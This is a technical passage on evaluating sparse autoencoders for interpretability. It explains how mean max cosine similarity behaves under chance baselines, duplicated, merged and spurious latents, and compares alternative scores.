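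For d = 128 and M = 8,192, the distribution F(x)^M has a mean of 0.33 and a mode of about 0.32, and 95% of random directions would fall between 0.29 and 0.39. The lower peak is therefore where we would expect it by chance. Huben also tested the peak's shape in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* by comparing all the values below 0.5 with those from random dictionaries of the same two sizes. The comparison used the earthmover distance, which measures how far the mass of one histogram must move to turn it into another. The learned histogram was generally slightly further from the random ones than they were from each other, but the distances were within a factor of two, and in one case the learned histogram was closer.

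For scale, Huben added a comparison with 16,384 random directions instead of 8,192. That histogram was much further from all the others, even though doubling the width changes the mean by only about 0.014. The match is close enough to distinguish the right width from one twice as large, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Low cosines show that these latents have no counterpart in the larger dictionary, but they don't explain why. Huben says the latents could be dead, noise, or meaningful features that the larger dictionary missed. Later evidence from another model makes the first explanation more plausible. Templeton, Batson and Henighan recall in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* that most latents in Anthropic's very wide SAEs fired extremely rarely. When the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated that work, the decoder directions of such latents were indistinguishable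 from random. A latent that almost never fires receives almost no training signal, so its direction would plausibly stay close to where it started.

### Correcting for chance

Random matches can make up a large part of a score. In Huben's data, fewer than a quarter of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a close counterpart in the larger one. If a quarter had a cosine of 1 and the rest were at the chance level of 0.33, the mean would be 0.50, and half of that would come from latents without a close counterpart.

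One correction is to divide the score S by the chance level, as Liu does. The other rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and perfect recovery stays at 1:

(S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

The rescaled score has the same form as Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance. For Liu's transformer trained on modular arithmetic, with S = 0.73 and S₀ = 0.30, the ratio is 2.44 and the rescaled score is 0.61.

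The ratio to chance and the rescaled score can rank results differently. Liu also trained SAEs on Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024-dimensional activations, and found that their agreement with one another scored 4.3 to 4.7 times random after enough training. That ratio is far higher than the small transformer's, but the rescaled score is lower, at about 0.4 to 0.5 compared with 0.61. The ratio is high because the chance level in 1,024 dimensions is only 0.10 to 0.12 for widths between 1,000 and 10,000, so the raw scores are only between 0.4 and 0.6.

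The ratio misleads here because its maximum is 1/S₀. At a chance level of 0.30, a perfect score is only 3.3 times chance, while at 0.11 it is about nine times chance. The ratio works well for the narrower question of whether a dictionary has moved away from chance at all. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses its null this way and reports that, with limited compute, the similarity between decoders could stay within 1.5% of the null even though reconstruction seemed to have converged.

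The rescaled score is better for comparisons across set-ups. If a share p of the planted features has a best-match cosine of 1 and all the others are at chance, then S = p + (1 − p)S₀, and the rescaled score is p. In the example from Huben's data, it is one quarter, the share of latents that had a counterpart. When most cosines lie between chance and 1, the rescaled score does not correspond to a share of features.

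Each way of summarising the cosines has its own chance level. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports medians, and for 256 latents in 64 dimensions the median best-match cosine of random directions is 0.34, slightly below the mean of 0.35. The ten settings in its main experiment had medians between 0.47 and 0.73. On a scale where random directions score 0 and perfect recovery scores 1, the lowest of these is 0.20 rather than 0.47.

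The correction also shows that chance explains little of the gain from greater width in that paper. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 with the other settings fixed raised the median from 0.57 to 0.71, but random directions would have gained only about 0.02.

One-to-one matching has a lower chance level than MMCS because when several latents have the same nearest direction, only one can be matched to it. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations, estimates this chance level by applying the same matching procedure to two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size. This approach works for any score and also accounts for whether the cosines are signed or absolute.

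### Raw data points as a dictionary

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, but the dictionaries Peigné filled with randomly sampled data points are a harder one. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* reports an MMCS above 0.60 for these dictionaries before training, and its summary gives about 0.65. In 128 dimensions, this is more than twice the chance level. The rescaled score would be about 0.5 even before the SAE has learned anything.

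The score is so high because each data point is a sum of only a few planted features. If those features are roughly perpendicular, the cosine between the point x and one of the features in it is

cos(x, f₁) ≈ c₁ / √(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ²)

where k is the number of active features. With five active features and equal coefficients this is 1/√5, or 0.45, already well above what a random direction achieves in 128 dimensions.

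Taking the maximum raises the score further. With as many data points as features, and five active features per point, each feature appears in about five points on average, and MMCS uses only the highest cosine similarity among them. This tends to come from a point where the feature has a large coefficient or few other features are active. If the feature's coefficient is 1 and four others have coefficients of 0.6, the cosine is 0.64. If only one other feature is active and its coefficient is equal, the cosine is 0.71 for both features.

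Zhang's bound does not apply to a dictionary of raw data points, because the planted features produced those points and so are not random with respect to the dictionary. But nearly all of its directions are mixtures of several features, which an SAE is meant to separate. A score above the geometric chance level shows only that a dictionary contains information about the planted features, which the raw data also contains.

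A less demanding baseline copies only the overall shape of the data. For their tests on language models, Korznikov and colleagues froze SAE decoders at random directions, drawn either uniformly or with the covariance of the model's activations, which favours the directions along which the activations vary most. They tested a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs, on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. It explained 43% of the variance with uniform directions, 57% with covariance-matched ones and 85% when fully trained.

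Matching the data's covariance would help random directions much less with MMCS on toy data. With 256 equally common features in 128 dimensions, 256 covariance-matched random directions would score about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for uniform ones and more than 0.60 for Peigné's data points. The data points score higher because the data is sparse, so each point contains a lot of a few features, whereas a covariance-matched direction contains a little of every feature.

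The advantage therefore shrinks when more features are active at once. Marks and colleagues had 36 active features per point in 256 dimensions. The typical cosine between a point and one of its features would then be about 1/√36, or 0.17, which is slightly below the chance level of 0.19 for their 512 latents. Taking the best of many points would still raise the score, but by much less than in Peigné's data. No single formula covers all these cases, so researchers have to measure the raw-data score for their own data, which only requires putting M data points in place of the dictionary.

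Using random training points as a baseline could change how some published results look. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, each data point combines about eight features, with coefficients between 1 and 2, in 64 dimensions. Among 256 such points, a feature would appear in about eight, with a typical cosine of about a third. A rough estimate for the highest of those eight cosines is 0.5. Eight of the ten settings had medians between 0.47 and 0.59. All of them beat the geometric chance level of 0.34, but by this estimate they may have been little or no better than 256 random training points.

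Initialising SAEs from data is now also a recognised technique. OSU NLP Group's *Datapoint Initialization* credits it to both Anthropic and Peigné and describes the current recipe, which is to subtract the data mean from each sampled point and blend the result with a random vector. Anthropic suggests a weight of 0.8 on the data point for ordinary SAEs. An SAE initialised this way will usually score above the geometric chance level at step 0, so any claim about what training achieved must account for the score before training.

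Data can also enter the dictionary partway through training. Liu found that resampling dead latents (giving them new weights during training) raised agreement between runs to 0.888 at the tenth epoch, but agreement then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu calls this a "phantom consistency artifact". A common form of resampling points dead latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. If two runs on the same data picked similar inputs, their dictionaries would agree for a while without having learned the same features, and comparing their score with that of random directions would not reveal this.

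## How does the score treat duplicated and merged latents?

A trained dictionary often doesn't have exactly one latent per planted feature. Several latents may point towards the same feature, or one latent may point between several. MMCS doesn't account for either case, because each planted feature contributes only its largest cosine with any latent. Exact copies of a latent leave the score unchanged, inexact copies can raise it, and a single latent can be the best match for many features.

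### Exact copies

Copying a latent repeats its column in the table of cosines. No row maximum changes, so the MMCS stays the same however many copies there are.

Duplicated latents lower the score only if the SAE is too narrow to also have a latent for every feature. The 2022 toy data had 512 features in 256 dimensions. An SAE of width 1,024 that found every feature exactly twice would have an MMCS of 1, the same as an SAE of width 512 that found each feature once. Once every feature has its latent, the remaining latents don't affect the score, whether they are copies or match nothing at all.

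At width 512, every copy takes the place of a feature. Suppose 51 of the 512 latents are copies and the other 461 each match a different feature exactly. The 51 missing features still have a best-match cosine of about 0.19 by chance, so the MMCS is

(461 + 51 × 0.19) / 512 ≈ 0.92

Replacing the copies with random directions would also give a score of 0.92. The loss comes entirely from the features left out, and the score does not measure what the SAE did with the 51 latents.

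Latents that share a direction may still do different jobs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that latents with identical decoder directions need never fire on the same input, even if reconstruction is exact. They also model a split, in which one SAE has a single latent for a feature and another SAE divides the same inputs among several latents, all with the same direction. To compare firing, they use a cosine between activations:

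E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

where hⱼ and hₖ are the activations of the two latents and E is the mean over inputs. If four latents each take a quarter of the squared activation, each has a similarity of √(1/4), or 0.5, with the single latent. Every decoder cosine is 1, so MMCS gives both SAEs full marks for this feature. But a researcher who used one of the four latents as a detector would miss most of the feature's occurrences.

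Training produces duplicate latents more readily under some sparsity rules than others. If two latents have the same direction and each takes half the activation that one would have had, the reconstruction and a penalty on the sum of the activations both stay the same. In a TopK SAE, though, the pair would take up two of the k places for one feature, leaving fewer for other features.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) also notes that the sum penalty does little to discourage duplicates. The paper measures how close each latent in several SAEs is to its nearest neighbour. Very close pairs were generally uncommon, though some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, all of those close neighbours were dead over more than 250 million tokens of text. In SAEs for Inception-v1,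 an image-recognition network, a meaningful share of latents had a very close neighbour.

### Inexact copies

If the copies of a feature are imperfect, MMCS counts only the one with the highest cosine similarity to it. Suppose a planted feature f has length 1 and each of k latents has direction f + g, where g is a random error drawn independently for each latent, with d independent normal coordinates of variance 1/d. Each error has a length of about 1 and is nearly perpendicular to f, so each latent lies about 45 degrees from f and has a cosine of about 0.71 with it.

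The calculation is simplest if every g has length exactly 1. Writing c for the cosine between f and g,

cos(f, f + g) = (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2)

In 100 dimensions, c has a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 10 such values averages about 0.15 and the largest of 100 about 0.25, which gives best-match cosines of 0.76 and 0.79. When the error g is Gaussian, its length also varies, and a shorter error gives a closer match, so the best copy scores slightly higher. The scores are then about 0.71 for one copy, 0.77 for the best of 10 and 0.80 for the best of 100.

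If every planted feature had 100 copies of this kind, the MMCS would be 0.80, although the average latent's cosine similarity to its feature would still be 0.71. With 100 planted features, the score rises even after correcting for chance, from 0.61 with one copy of each feature to 0.69 with 100 copies. Duplication can change the count of recovered features much more. At a threshold of 0.80, a single copy would pass about 1% of the time, but at least one of 100 copies would pass nearly 60% of the time.

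Nobody could pick out the copy closest to f on a real network, because that requires knowing f. Averaging the copies doesn't, and it gives a far closer match. The error in the mean of 10 copies has a tenth of the variance of a single copy's error, so the mean's cosine with f is about 1/√1.1, or 0.95. MMCS overstates the quality of a typical latent here and understates how well f can be recovered from all the copies together.

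The gain from taking the best of several copies depends on three conditions. The copies' errors must be at least partly independent, because if every copy has the same error, the best is no better than the rest. The dimension must be fairly low, since the spread of the cosines shrinks as 1/√d. In 768 dimensions, the best of 100 copies reaches only 0.74. The matches must also be mediocre. If copies have a typical cosine of 0.99 in 100 dimensions, the best of 100 reaches only about 0.993.

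Extra width can lead an SAE to represent a few directions many times. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives an example with data in 100 dimensions, where each point is one of two opposite vectors plus Gaussian noise. Two latents would be ideal, but the paper argues that a wide SAE does better on its training objective with far more than two, for any sparsity coefficient and any amount of data. If the surplus latents ended up near individual data points, they would be noisy copies much like f + g. Most SAE tests on planted data add no noise, so this cause of redundancy may be less common there.

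### Latents between features

A merged latent points between two or more planted features. Suppose it lies exactly halfway between f₁ and f₂, which are at an angle θ to each other. Its direction is f₁ + f₂, and its cosine with either feature is

(1 + cos θ) / √(2 + 2 cos θ) = √((1 + cos θ) / 2) = cos(θ/2)

If f₁ and f₂ are at right angles, a merged latent that points midway between them has a cosine of cos 45°, or 0.71, with each. If no other latent is closer to either feature, the merged latent is the best match for both and adds 1.41 to the sum of best-match cosines. A latent that matched f₁ exactly would add only 1, because its cosine with f₂ is 0.

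MMCS therefore favours mixtures when there are fewer latents than features. Suppose the planted features are all at right angles to one another. The squares of a latent's cosines with them then add up to at most 1. If the latent is the best match for m features, its cosines with those features add up to at most √m, which it reaches when all of them equal 1/√m. For M latents and n features, with M no larger than n, it follows that

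MMCS ≤ √(M/n)

A dictionary reaches this limit if each latent is an equal mixture of n/M features and no two latents share a feature. A dictionary of M exact features scores only M/n. With half as many latents as features, the mixtures score 0.71 and the exact features score 0.50. With a quarter as many, the scores are 0.50 and 0.25. Mixing has no advantage at M = n, where exact recovery scores 1.

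The quarter-width case matters because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs of that size for their benchmark. The benchmark's 16,384 features cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so the features missing from an exact dictionary would still have some chance similarity to its latents. That would raise the exact dictionary's MMCS to about 0.35, well below the 0.50 for mixtures of four features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider such mixing a failure that better SAEs should avoid, so MMCS would be a poor choice for their purpose.

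*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an SAE with a single latent, trained on two planted features, f₁ and f₂, at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the latent learned f₁ exactly. The decoder bias picked up some of f₂, but MMCS does not include the bias, so the SAE scores (1 + 0)/2, or 0.50. A latent halfway between the two features would have scored 0.71, even though it isolates neither feature.

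A shortage of latents thus need not lead to merging if the features are independent, but it can if they are correlated. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used five planted features, with an average of 2.0 active per input, and trained an SAE that could use only 1.8 latents per input. Four of the latents tracked features 1 to 4. When feature 0 was positively correlated with those features, each of the four latents also contained some of feature 0's direction. When the correlation was negative, they contained some of the opposite direction, and when there was no correlation, they did not mix features.

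Mild mixing of this kind hardly lowers the MMCS. If f₀ and f₁ are at right angles, a latent with direction f₁ + 0.2f₀ still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with f₁. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when features were more strongly correlated, latents detected their features slightly less well but the SAEs explained more variance, so reconstruction error would not reveal the mixing either.

Merging can also happen when there is a latent for every feature. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), an SAE with four latents recovered four planted features perfectly when they fired independently. That changed when feature 1 fired only alongside feature 0, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The SAE can then give latent 1 the direction f₀ + f₁ and keep latent 0 inactive whenever feature 1 is present, which reconstructs the input just as well with one active latent instead of two. If the merger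 is complete and the features are at right angles, the best-match cosines are 1, 0.71, 1 and 1, and the MMCS is 0.93. Merging lowers the score here because an exact latent for feature 1 would have had a cosine of 1.

Above a certain cosine, no latent can match two features at once. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) proves that a latent can have an absolute cosine above cos(θ/2) with at most one planted feature, where θ is the smallest angle between any two planted features, ignoring sign. The limit cannot be lower, because a latent halfway between the closest two features has an absolute cosine of cos(θ/2) with both. For 512 random features in 256 dimensions, the closest pair typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.28, so the limit is about 0.80. If a score counted only features with best-match cosines above 0.80, each counted feature would therefore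 need its own latent. MMCS has no such cut-off, so it also includes matches below 0.80, where features can share a latent.

If two features point in nearly opposite directions, a latent halfway between them has a cosine similarity close to 0 with both. But if the score uses absolute cosine, a single latent along their common line can appear to recover both, as in Bal's experiment.

### Duplicates in the reverse score

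Reverse MMCS averages over latents, so a copied latent counts twice. In the earlier example in the plane, adding one copy of a₂, the latent that matches f₂ exactly, raises the reverse MMCS from 0.80 to 0.85, and adding ten copies raises it to 0.95. The forward score stays at 0.69 in both cases, and f₃ is as badly represented as before.

A dictionary made only of copies of one planted feature has a reverse MMCS of 1. On 512 random features in 256 dimensions, its forward MMCS by signed cosine would be about 0.002. This is far below the chance level of 0.19 because each feature has only one latent direction to match.

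The next table compares the two scores for 100 planted features at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions. The noisy copies are the f + g latents with independent Gaussian errors.

| Dictionary | Latents | MMCS | Reverse MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature once | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Every feature twice | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 features, twice each | 100 | 0.50 | 1 |
| One feature, 100 times | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
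| Halfway latents, one per pair of features | 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 noisy copies of every feature | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 100 noisy copies of every feature | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The reverse score does not rise with the number of noisy copies, because it averages over all of them. It is also lower for the halfway latents than for any set of exact features, even a small one. Both scores are the same for a dictionary that has every feature once and one that has every feature twice.

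Comparisons between training runs also average over latents, and duplicates can inflate these averages even when each latent may have only one partner. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the SAE's encoder with an optimisation for each input and added a penalty on similar latents that fire together. Without that penalty, 5,564 of the 12,288 latents trained on CLIP, an image model, were duplicates, and so were 3,191 of the 12,288 trained on the language model Pythia-160M. One-to-one matching between runs gave mean cosines of 0.85 for CLIP and 0.84 for Pythia. When they merged latents with cosines above 0.6, the means fell to 0.78 and 0.79.

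The likely reason is that when both runs contain several copies of the same direction, each copy matches one in the other run, and the feature counts several times. A cosine of 0.6 is a loose threshold for duplicates because it allows an angle of 53 degrees, so some of the removed latents may have represented different but related features. When Choi and colleagues used stricter thresholds, they removed fewer latents and the means moved back towards their original values.

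### Maximum cosine and one-to-one pairing in practice

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* provides the main evidence that letting latents share a best match does little harm. Paulo and Belrose preferred one-to-one pairing to the maximum cosine because, under the maximum, many latents in one SAE can map to the same latent in another. But in their TopK SAEs, which had 32,768 latents and were trained on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, most latents had the same cosine under both methods, and the mean was only slightly higher without one-to-one pairing.

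Both means fell when the dictionary was wider or more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose counted 42% of latents as common to two runs, and the choice of method barely affected this share.

This is good evidence that most latents in these SAEs did not share their nearest neighbour with another latent. TopK training may be part of the reason. Choi and colleagues found almost no duplicates in their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, although those were narrower and came from a different part of the model. A latent's second-best match can also be almost as close as its best. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best and second-best cosines with a given vector differ by only about 0.01, so one-to-one pairing barely lowers the score of a latent with no real counterpart.

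The comparison does not settle the toy case because it involves no planted features. If two runs learned the same set of halfway latents, every latent would have an exact twin in the other run, so the maximum cosine and the one-to-one pairing would both average 1. The MMCS between the same dictionaries and the planted features would be only 0.71. Duplicates that were identical in both runs would also match perfectly under both methods. A small gap between the two methods means that few latents have the same closest match, but it does not show whether either dictionary contains the true features.

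The two methods can also disagree when the numbers of latents and features differ. With half as many latents as features, some features have to share a best match. Latents halfway between two features would then get a higher MMCS than exact copies of half the features, but a lower matched mean cosine as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it.

Exact duplicates should matter most when the dictionary is no wider than the planted set, because every copy then displaces a feature. Inexact duplicates should matter most when researchers compare widths on low-dimensional data and the best-match cosines are around 0.7, because a wider SAE could then score higher even if its latents were no better on average. This is unlikely to distort the original 2022 heat maps much. Even if an SAE with eight times as many latents as features had eight independent noisy copies of each feature, the best-match cosine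 in 256 dimensions would rise only from 0.71 to 0.74, which is not enough to make poor recovery look like success.

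## Why do surplus spurious latents cost nothing?

An SAE with more latents than planted features often has some that match no feature better than chance. These spurious latents don't lower the MMCS, however many there are, because the score uses only the latent closest to each feature. That suits a researcher who wants to know whether the dictionary contains the features, but not one who has to work out what each latent means.

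### Adding a latent never lowers the score

Take any dictionary and add one more direction b. For each planted feature fᵢ, the new best-match cosine is

max(maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, aⱼ), cos(fᵢ, b)) ≥ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, aⱼ)

Adding spurious latents lowers none of the n terms in the mean, so it cannot lower the MMCS. The same argument applies to absolute cosines, the median best-match cosine, and any count of features above a threshold.

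A latent that is not the best match for any feature does not affect the score. Leaving ties aside, n planted features have at most n best matches, so at least M − n of the M latents have no effect. The widest SAEs that did well in the 2022 toy experiments had about 4,096 latents for 512 features, so at least 3,584 latents could have pointed anywhere without lowering the score.

This applies to adding latents to a finished dictionary. Training a wider SAE produces a new dictionary, and its MMCS may well be lower.

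Recall has the same problem in document search. It is the share of relevant documents that a search returns, so a search that returns every document has perfect recall. That search also has very low precision, which is the share of returned documents that are relevant. MMCS is a graded form of recall, and the reverse MMCS is roughly the matching precision.

Suppose an experimenter plants 100 features at right angles to one another in 100 dimensions. The dictionary contains all 100 exactly, along with 900 random directions. The MMCS is 1. A random direction's largest cosine with any of the features is about 0.251 on average, so the reverse MMCS is

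(100 × 1 + 900 × 0.251) / 1000 ≈ 0.33

| Random latents added | MMCS | Reverse MMCS | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 900 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 9,900 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Correcting the MMCS for chance makes no difference here, since it leaves a perfect score at 1.

Tajfar and Tajfar built a less tidy dictionary of this kind to test their theorems about when a recovered feature stays recovered after the dictionary changes. They planted 384 random features in 100 dimensions and assembled a dictionary of 1,024 directions without training. Of these directions, 346 are noisy copies of different features, 20 lie halfway between two features that are close together, and 658 are random. The other 38 planted features have no copy.

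At an absolute cosine threshold of 0.927, the dictionary recovers 141 of the 384 features. The recipe gives an estimated MMCS of about 0.85 by absolute cosine, because the copies have a mean cosine of about 0.90 with their features, and most features without a copy have a best match of about 0.34 by chance. The mean for the copies follows from their noise, which has a typical length between 0 and 0.9 in each copy. Deleting all 658 random directions would lower the MMCS by less than 0.005 and leave the count at 141, but it would raise the reverse MMCS from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

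In one test, Tajfar and Tajfar added slight noise to every direction, which changed whether 2 of the 384 features counted as recovered. When they also removed 64 directions and added 32 random ones, the count rose to 11. The additions cannot have made any feature lose its match, and a random direction in 100 dimensions has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.927. The removals must therefore account for nearly all of the difference.

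### Can padding alone fake recovery?

Since extra directions never hurt, one could try to raise the score by adding a great many of them. Zhang's bound limits how close M directions can come to a random planted feature. Solving it for M gives the least number of directions that could reach a cosine of s without any information about the features:

M ≈ (1 − s²)^(−(d−1)/2)

For s = 0.9, the base is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The table compares this minimum with the number of random directions that would give an MMCS of 0.9 using signed cosine. The number of random directions is larger because the minimum allows for absolute cosines and overstates how much of the sphere each direction covers.

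| Dimensions | Minimum for a cosine of 0.9 | Random directions for an MMCS of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 110 |
| 8 | 330 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 8,400 |
| 20 | 7 million | 44 million |
| 100 | 5 × 10³⁵ | 10³⁷ |
| 128 | 10⁴⁶ | 10⁴⁷ |

A dictionary of 10,000 latents could reach 0.9 this way only in about 12 dimensions or fewer. The problem therefore affects only very small toy models, such as the eight-dimensional ones that Bal and *Position* used. Bal's SAE had 128 latents, too few to reach a mean of 0.9 by padding, but an untrained dictionary of 2,000 latents in the same space would reach it.

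Korznikov and colleagues ran their toy experiment in 100 dimensions, where padding with spurious latents could not have produced a high score. Even a mean of 0.5 would take at least 1.5 million directions, and their SAEs had 3,200.

Directions taken from the data are a bigger risk, because Zhang's bound does not apply to them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses a toy model in which 10 nearly perpendicular features in 50 dimensions each fire with probability 0.2, always at the same strength. About 30% of the data points with at least one active feature contain exactly one, and each of those is a perfect copy of its feature. An untrained dictionary made of 100 data points with at least one active feature would have an MMCS of about 0.99. Its reverse MMCS would be about 0.74, because most of its directions are mixtures.

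Bolik and colleagues did not score their SAEs by MMCS, so this does not affect their results. But on similar data, MMCS could not distinguish an SAE that had separated the features from one that had memorised 100 inputs. With 50 features instead of 10, only about one data point in 5,600 contains a single feature, so this shortcut disappears.

Pooling several dictionaries can raise MMCS in any dimension. If ten SAEs each independently recovered a random half of the features, the combined dictionary would miss only about 0.1% of them, and its MMCS would be close to 1.

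### The case for ignoring the surplus

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers working on a real model choose the width without knowing the number of features. A toy experiment can reproduce this situation by trying many widths. A score that penalised every surplus latent would then partly measure how well the experimenter had guessed the width.

Making a dictionary wider than the planted set can also improve recovery. Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, planted 70 directions in 50 dimensions and generated 300 training signals, each a mixture of three directions. They then learned dictionaries of 70 to 500 directions. Up to a point, wider dictionaries came closer to the planted directions and had lower error on new signals. Beyond that point, the dictionaries were too large for 300 signals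 and overfitted.

To compare dictionaries of different sizes, Sulam and colleagues needed a distance that worked for any width. They used

D = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ min(‖fᵢ − aⱼ‖², ‖fᵢ + aⱼ‖²)

For vectors of length 1, the distance D equals 2(1 − MMCS), where MMCS is computed with absolute cosine similarity. D is 0 exactly when every planted direction has a perfect match, whatever else the dictionary contains.

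They also proved that this one-sided distance limits the reconstruction error. Suppose each signal has k active features with independent coefficients of mean 0 and equal variance. One can replace each active feature with its closest latent and keep the coefficient, flipping its sign if the latent points the other way. The errors of the k replacements are uncorrelated, so the total squared error is on average a fraction D of the signal's variance. The best reconstruction from k latents does at least as well. With an MMCS of 0.95, it leaves at most 10% of the variance unexplained, and surplus latents cannot raise this limit. SAE toy data usually has positive coefficients, whose mean is not 0, so the limit does not apply exactly.

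Random padding could not explain much of why the wider dictionaries came closer, since going from 70 to 500 random directions in 50 dimensions raises the maximum absolute cosine expected by chance only from about 0.36 to 0.44. Memorised signals are a more serious possibility. If the coefficients are normally distributed and the features roughly perpendicular, the absolute cosine between a signal and one of its three features is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each feature appears in about 13 of the 300 training signals, and the largest of 13 such values averages about 0.92, so a dictionary that copied the signals would have received about that score.

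The next step of the study largely resolves this objection. Sulam and colleagues reduced the wide dictionaries to the original number of directions, with a procedure they proved correct when the planted directions do not overlap too much. The reduced dictionaries were consistently closer to the planted directions than dictionaries learned at that size from the start, so the extra width had helped the method find those directions, and the surplus could be removed afterwards.

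Other work on dictionary learning also uses one-sided distances. *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) finds the closest learned direction to each true one and averages 1 − |cos|. This average equals 1 − MMCS, and LGM used it two years before MMCS appeared in SAE research.

Pali and Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, take the largest distance instead of the mean, so their measure depends only on the worst-recovered feature. They note that it is asymmetric but see an advantage in that it can compare dictionaries of different sizes. In their example, one learned direction lies halfway between two planted ones, another is an equal mixture of all the planted directions, and the rest match planted directions exactly. In 100 dimensions, the distance from the planted set to the learned set is 0.77. The distance from the learned set to the planted set is 1.34, because the mixture is 84 degrees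 from every planted direction.

### The problem for someone reading the dictionary

Without the planted features, nobody can tell which latents don't affect the score. A researcher who picked latents at random would therefore spend most of their time on meaningless directions. Each pick would have a one in ten chance of being a feature in the dictionary with 900 random latents, and about a one in three chance of being a copy of a feature, however noisy, in Tajfar and Tajfar's dictionary.

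It may also be hard to tell which latents are meaningless. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* took 300 latents from an ordinary TopK SAE trained on Pythia-70M and had a language model describe what each responded to. All 300 received valid explanations, yet fewer than 2% of the latents in such SAEs recurred across three training runs by the paper's strict criterion. A latent that fails to recur is not necessarily spurious, but these results suggest that a plausible explanation does little to help decide which latents to ignore.

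The procedure of Sulam and colleagues shows that spurious latents can in principle be separated from the rest without knowing the planted features. But their proof assumes data generated by a sparse dictionary whose directions overlap little, and a language model's activations may not meet those conditions. MMCS also doesn't measure how easy the separation is. Two SAEs can both score 0.95 even if one has a tenth as many spurious latents and is therefore more useful for interpretability.

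### Scores that count spurious latents

Reverse MMCS is the obvious remedy, but it penalises width heavily. Suppose an SAE from the 2022 sweep had 4,096 latents, of which 512 matched all 512 planted features exactly and the other 3,584 pointed in random directions. Its reverse MMCS would be about 0.29 despite perfect recovery, because at such widths the score mainly reflects the surplus latents.

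Averaging the forward and reverse scores gives a symmetrised mean, an idea that also predates SAEs. *Dictionary learning approach to monitoring of wind turbine drivetrain bearings* (2019) compares a machine's current dictionary with a baseline from when the machine was healthy, using a distance that Skretting and Engan defined. The distance is the average angle from each direction in either dictionary to the closest direction in the other. Treating the dictionaries equally makes sense here because they have the same number of directions and neither is the ground truth.

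With planted features, the symmetrised mean can give nearly the same score to a dictionary with surplus latents and one with missing features. The dictionary with all 100 features and 900 random latents has a symmetrised mean of 0.663. A dictionary with only 33 of the 100 features and no other latents has an MMCS of 0.33 and a reverse MMCS of 1, which average to 0.665.

The result also depends on the averaging method. For the dictionary with 900 random latents, the mean of the two scores is 0.66, but the mean of all 1,100 individual cosines is 0.39, because the latents outnumber the features ten to one.

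Reporting recall and precision separately avoids both problems. Bolik and colleagues did this for firing instead of directions. They compared the latents that fired when two planted features appeared together with the expected latents, which were those that fired for either feature alone. Recall was the share of expected latents that still fired, and precision was the share of firing latents that were expected. In narrow SAEs trained on the data with 10 features, recall fell while precision stayed close to 1. A single combined score could not have shown that the SAEs were losing expected latents but rarely activating unexpected ones.

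Another remedy is to remove dead latents, which never fire, before computing any scores. By the monotonicity argument, this can lower the forward MMCS but never raise it. If the score drops, some feature's closest latent never fired, as in some of Bal's SAEs, and the lower score is fairer. Removing dead latents also stops them from lowering the reverse score or the score in a comparison between training runs.

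Unused latents can matter a lot in such comparisons. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* compared SAEs with and without a penalty on the squared weights, using MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With the penalty, the share of latents that recurred between runs by the strict criterion rose from 1.7% to 12.5%, or 22.5% of those that counted as alive. Yet the symmetrised mean between runs fell from 0.48 to 0.39, which would suggest less agreement.

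The two percentages imply that more than 40% of the latents in the penalised SAEs did not count as alive, which probably explains why the mean fell. In the paper, a latent counts as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1, whether or not it fires. In the paper's language-model experiments, the mean covered only live latents and rose from at most 0.32 without the penalty to about 0.7 with it.

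Neither test removes active spurious latents. Many training methods keep latents from dying. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a common one, which trains dead latents on what the SAE fails to reconstruct. It also cautions that active latents need further evaluation before anyone identifies them with features. Tajfar and Tajfar trained their SAEs with another method, which raises the bias of any silent latent until it fires.

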